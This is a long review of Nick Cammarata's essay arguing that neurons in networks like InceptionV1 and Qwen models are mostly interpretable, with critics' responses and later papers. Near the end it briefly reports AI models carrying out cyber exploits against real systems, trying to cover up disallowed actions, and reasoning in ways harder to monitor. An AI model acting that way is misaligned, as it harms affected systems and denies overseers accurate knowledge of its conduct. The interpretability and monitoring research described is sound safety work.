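Critics had already asked whether sparse autoencoders find features that a network really uses. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata asked whether researchers had ever needed them. He was the first author of both curve essays and had sorted the photographs for neuron 3b:379 by hand. By then he worked at the AI startup Goodfire, where he wrote *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay that he labelled an informal working hypothesis. In it he withdrew two of the Circuits thread's best-known results, both of which he had helped to publish: the neuron for cats and cars, and the circuit that seemed to hide a car among dog neurons.

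### An overflowing network

Cammarata treats superposition as a claim about how networks learn. A network with enough neurons groups related things together. According to the hypothesis, once it runs short, it starts to combine unrelated things in the same neuron because they rarely interfere. Many such combinations would work almost equally well, so nobody can learn much from the fact that cats and cars share a neuron. Researchers who accept this usually end up studying a sparse autoencoder instead of the network itself.

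He now thinks this was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and blames faults in the network's design and in the tools. The design made the later layers overflow. When he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers came out messy again, and he followed the least legible neurons he could find. They had expanded to detect things related to what they already detected, rather than random ones.

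According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a summary of the essay on the Chinese technology news site Leiphone (雷峰网), feature visualization took shortcuts that made the neurons look messier than they were. ImageNet has so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the optimized images even when the neuron didn't need them, and people who read the images literally mistook the neurons for animal detectors. Cammarata's team tuned the settings that restrain the optimization so that the image follows the path along which real photographs activate the neuron. They also made images for the most negative end of each neuron's range and looked for a description that fitted both ends.

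Both changes address known weaknesses. Geirhos and colleagues had found that optimized images and photographs of the same category produce activations with little in common through the first two-thirds of InceptionV1. The thread's members had also learned much about 3b:379 from the curves that produced its most negative activations. But a method tuned to stay close to photographs tends to produce recognizable pictures for any unit, perhaps even for a random mixture of neurons. A fair test would also apply the new method to random mixtures, as Bau and colleagues did when testing their automatic labels in 2017.

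### The retrained InceptionV1

The main evidence is a new version of the network, which Cammarata trained with a different architecture but the same size and training data. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer are easily interpretable, whereas the thread's members had found almost none in the original. He calls it "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand", and has put it online for anyone to browse.

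In the essay's opening summary, he describes the changes as ordinary improvements that engineers developed to help deep layers learn, and that made the neurons more readable as a side effect. 雷峰网 names ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, as one of the modern designs whose last layer he finds readable. Part of the diagnosis dates from 2020, when the catalogue of early vision, subtitled *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, attributed the first layer's untidy filters to a weak training signal. It also noted that InceptionV1 is older than Adam, an algorithm that adapts the size of each weight's training steps.

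The same summary describes no rating procedure or panel of raters for the figure of 99 to 100 per cent, so the figure is best taken as the judgement of Cammarata and his team. The last layer, mixed5b, is also a favourable place to look for readable neurons. It has 1,024 neurons and feeds the weights that produce scores for 1,000 categories, so a well-trained network could give each category roughly one neuron, which a person could easily name. Mixed4d and mixed4e, where the group found its mixed neurons, are a harder test. For these layers, Cammarata makes only the looser claim that the network is broadly legible all the way through.

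Not all earlier measurements suggest that better designs have clearer neurons. Two research groups found that batch normalization, a common improvement in the years after InceptionV1, made single neurons less selective or less interpretable. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested people on nine networks, participants did no better on ConvNeXt than on GoogLeNet. This was also true when they saw photographs, so bad visualizations can't explain it. Those tests sampled whole networks, so they don't contradict a claim about one layer. But they used outside judges and questions with right and wrong answers, and the new figure has neither. At the rate the same researchers estimated for GoogLeNet, about $25,000 for 7,000 units, testing 84 neurons of the retrained network would cost about $300.

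The experiments on size bear more directly on superposition, which should get worse in smaller networks. Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where the larger versions had several for particular kinds.

雷峰网 describes a more extreme case in mixed3b, the layer that contains the curve detectors. Cammarata cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual connections, so signals could not bypass the layer. All ten neurons were readable, but each responded to a wider range of features. One neuron for curves and rings replaced the ten curve detectors, and two neurons for circles replaced a larger set of specialized neurons.

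This shows that a network short of neurons can respond by generalizing. It is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because superposition also needs a wide enough layer. Two random directions in a layer of n neurons typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.046 for 480 neurons and 0.32 for 10. Features spread over ten neurons would therefore interfere with each other about seven times as much. A network that narrow might do best to give up fine distinctions, even if a wider one would use superposition. The 300-fold comparison is better evidence because it includes networks wide enough for superposition.

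According to 雷峰网, Cammarata also found that autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the neurons they were supposed to untangle. The large study of vision transformers found nearly the opposite, with blind raters judging autoencoder features easier to interpret than neurons at every layer. The difference in architecture may matter, since a transformer's layers all add to a shared running total, which InceptionV1 lacks.

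### A V shape and a face turned to the camera

In 2020 the group could find nothing in common among the cat faces, car fronts and cat legs that excite neuron 4e:55. Cammarata now thinks they share a V shape. 雷峰网's examples are the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame, the tapering front of a car and the spray from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels push the neuron's value in the opposite direction.

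The negative end, where balls suppress the neuron, is the more persuasive half of this account. If the neuron merely stored two unrelated subjects, there would be no reason for balls to suppress it. A shape shared by cats and cars is weaker evidence, because people can usually find one if they look for long enough. Cat legs fit less well, unless the old visualizations added them. A good test from the thread's own checklist is to show the neuron plain drawings of a V, with no fur or headlights. If it detects a V, the drawings should excite it at some widths and angles and not at others, as drawings of curves did for 3b:379.

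In 2019, Olah and Cammarata had found the other case, the car that seemed to be spread over dog neurons. It was the only such circuit they published and the only one Cammarata ever saw, and to his knowledge nobody has published a second. His main objection is that "nothing reads that combination". Superposition requires a later neuron that adds up the small contributions from the whole set, and if none exists, the network was not storing a car there.

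The new interpretation comes from AI agents, which traced gradients through the circuit and cut its connections to see what changed. According to 雷峰网, the supposed dog neurons detect left-right symmetric objects facing the camera. Dogs had filled the visualizations because ImageNet has far more dogs than cars. After these neurons, the signal passes into separate circuits for cars and dogs.

An invented example shows why such an arrangement needs no decoding. One neuron detects whether something faces the camera. A later car neuron adds its output to evidence of bodywork, and a later dog neuron adds the same output to evidence of fur. Both later neurons have a bias of −6.

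| Photograph | Facing the camera | Bodywork | Fur | Car neuron | Dog neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car from the front | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Dog from the front | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Car from the side | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron fires for both cars and dogs, but it serves a single function, and both later neurons use it for that function. Someone who saw only the photographs that activate it most strongly, most of which show dogs, would call it a dog neuron and treat the car as an exception.

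Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one subject and extends during training to related subjects, and from those to others. One language-model neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 雷峰网 describes an image neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and spreads to other yellow things, round things, a dog in a field of flowers and finally green broccoli. Cammarata traces the idea to a forgotten subsection of the group's 2021 study of CLIP.

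The danger is that a patient person can connect almost any two things by a series of plausible steps. Leavitt and Morcos had complained in 2020 about explanations like this, which no result could contradict. But recursive generalization does predict an order. If the neuron reached broccoli by way of yellow things, copies of the network saved during training should respond to yellow things first. Cammarata has watched neurons grow over training and reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. That is the right kind of evidence, although a person still has to decide whether each step counts as related. Retraining would also help, because if the folding were arbitrary, networks that start from different random weights should pair cats with something different each time.

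### The critics

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore has a commercial stake in how people receive that work.

Several researchers were unconvinced, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a News Room America summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought the hard problems remained as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the public would get too rosy a view of the field, since he estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01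 per cent of what goes on inside the leading models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall state of interpretability much.

Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 99 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. The essay's percentages concern the neurons, and understanding the neurons is only the first of Olah's two steps. Much work can remain in the second step. For example, the group recognised the curve detectors at a glance but never explained many of the small weights that feed them.

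Potts's complaint applies more to the essay than to the papers that followed. In reply to critics, Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said that the good news had limits and was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. He also promised technical results on modern language models, the first of which appeared in November.

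A different objection concerns the purpose of interpretability. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers wanted to reverse engineer language models partly to catch harmful behaviour that nobody had seen before. The range of prompts they test therefore matters a great deal, because a description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail on the unusual input that triggers harmful behaviour. In InceptionV1, for example, the curve neurons behaved predictably on photographs, but barely visible changes to a drawing moved their responses by several standard deviations.

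### Neurons in language models

Most of the argument has since moved to language models, whose neurons work a little differently. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that all layers share. Activations can be negative as well as positive, so researchers often describe the two signs, or poles, separately.

Cammarata recounts that audits in 2023 found few interpretable neurons. Anthropic's researchers gave the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could form no hypothesis about it, and a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In his preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, by contrast, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent had no explanation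 yet. Some apparent second jobs came from faults in the auditing tool. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to fire in unrelated passages, but there it was often detecting that the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

The first technical paper was *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neurons' activations to zero, the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest, although they accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

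They also tested the quality of written descriptions of neurons. AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a description of it, which a second model then used to make predictions.

- It judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It guessed the neuron's activation at each token. With the neuron switched off and these guesses in its place, the model regained 73 per cent of the performance that could be restored.
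- It wrote text that excited the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the easiest because it uses random text for comparison. A judge who wrongly believes that the Titanic neuron detects ships in general would still pass, since random text seldom mentions ships. Only passages about ferries would expose the mistake. The last test is much harder to pass with a vague description. It is the verbal counterpart of feature visualization, except that the input meant to excite the neuron comes from someone's explanation instead of the gradient.

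The sparsity result comes from a single model, and it differs from what Oikarinen and Weng found in the image classifier ResNet-50, where weak activations accounted for most of a neuron's effect. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published in 2026 under the pseudonym inneratom-ai, applied the same test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9 per cent.

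| Model | Share of neurons needed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as Tigges and colleagues measured it | 7.8% |
| Smallest Gemma 3 | 37.9% |
| Largest Gemma 3 | 21.5% |

The share of neurons needed per token fell with size in all four families of ordinary (dense) models. But the largest Gemma 3 still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, because it has about 35 times as many in total. The 7.8 per cent figure also counts only the blocks that the model selects for a token, not the one block that is always on. Whether large models are cleaner depends on the purpose, because a smaller share helps anyone who wants to know which neurons matter for a given word, but anyone who has to read them all has more to read.

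Two posts from Anthropic examined what a neuron outputs, whereas most earlier work had examined what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John", which its automatic description does not mention. The V shape of 4e:55 similarly makes sense of its odd pair of inputs. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

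They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so facts are spread out, which fits the case for superposition. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

Linsefors (2026) offers a possible compromise in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. She adds that a separate method for splitting networks into parts found fewer active parts than there are neurons. InceptionV1 can't settle this, because it has no residual stream. The Distill group made a similar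 guess about residual networks in 2021.

### Agents, and a change of priorities

If neurons are mostly readable, the thread's original plan looks less naive than it did in 2021, and it now needs less human labour. The group spent months on ten curve detectors, whereas Goodfire's agents now run the experiments, write the descriptions and check the predictions. Cammarata writes of "rapid normal science on the network itself", with experiments at the scale that agents allow. His account of the car circuit relied on agents for cuts and traces that would each have taken someone at least an afternoon to program in the thread's time.

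Using agents still requires deciding what counts as one job for a neuron, and agents can repeat a mistaken assumption across thousands of neurons much faster than a person could. Cammarata saw afterimages after staring at hundreds of curves, but that was a problem for only one neuron. A model that describes neurons and a related model that grades the descriptions may miss the same things across the whole network, so tests with a measurable outcome, such as restoring the performance lost when a neuron is turned off, matter more than they did in 2020.

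In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons by what excites them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. They also helped show that most tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead.

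Ten days later, on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team no longer puts fully understanding networks first. He recalled that the team's main aim had been to break models into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour, which is the programme of *Zoom In*. Over the past year, the team had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

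His reasons have little to do with whether neurons are clean. Models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigation, including cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Supervising models by reading what they write is also becoming harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team therefore wants tools that inspect a model's internal activity for misaligned thinking that the model does not put into words.

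Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular problems on the way to safe advanced AI, with empirical feedback to measure progress. This may be part of why Nanda thought the essay changed so little. A team that judges methods by what they can do now cares less about whether neurons or autoencoder features are a network's true parts than about which of them detects a model misbehaving, and Shone and Dunlap found that trained classifiers usually still beat neurons at detection.
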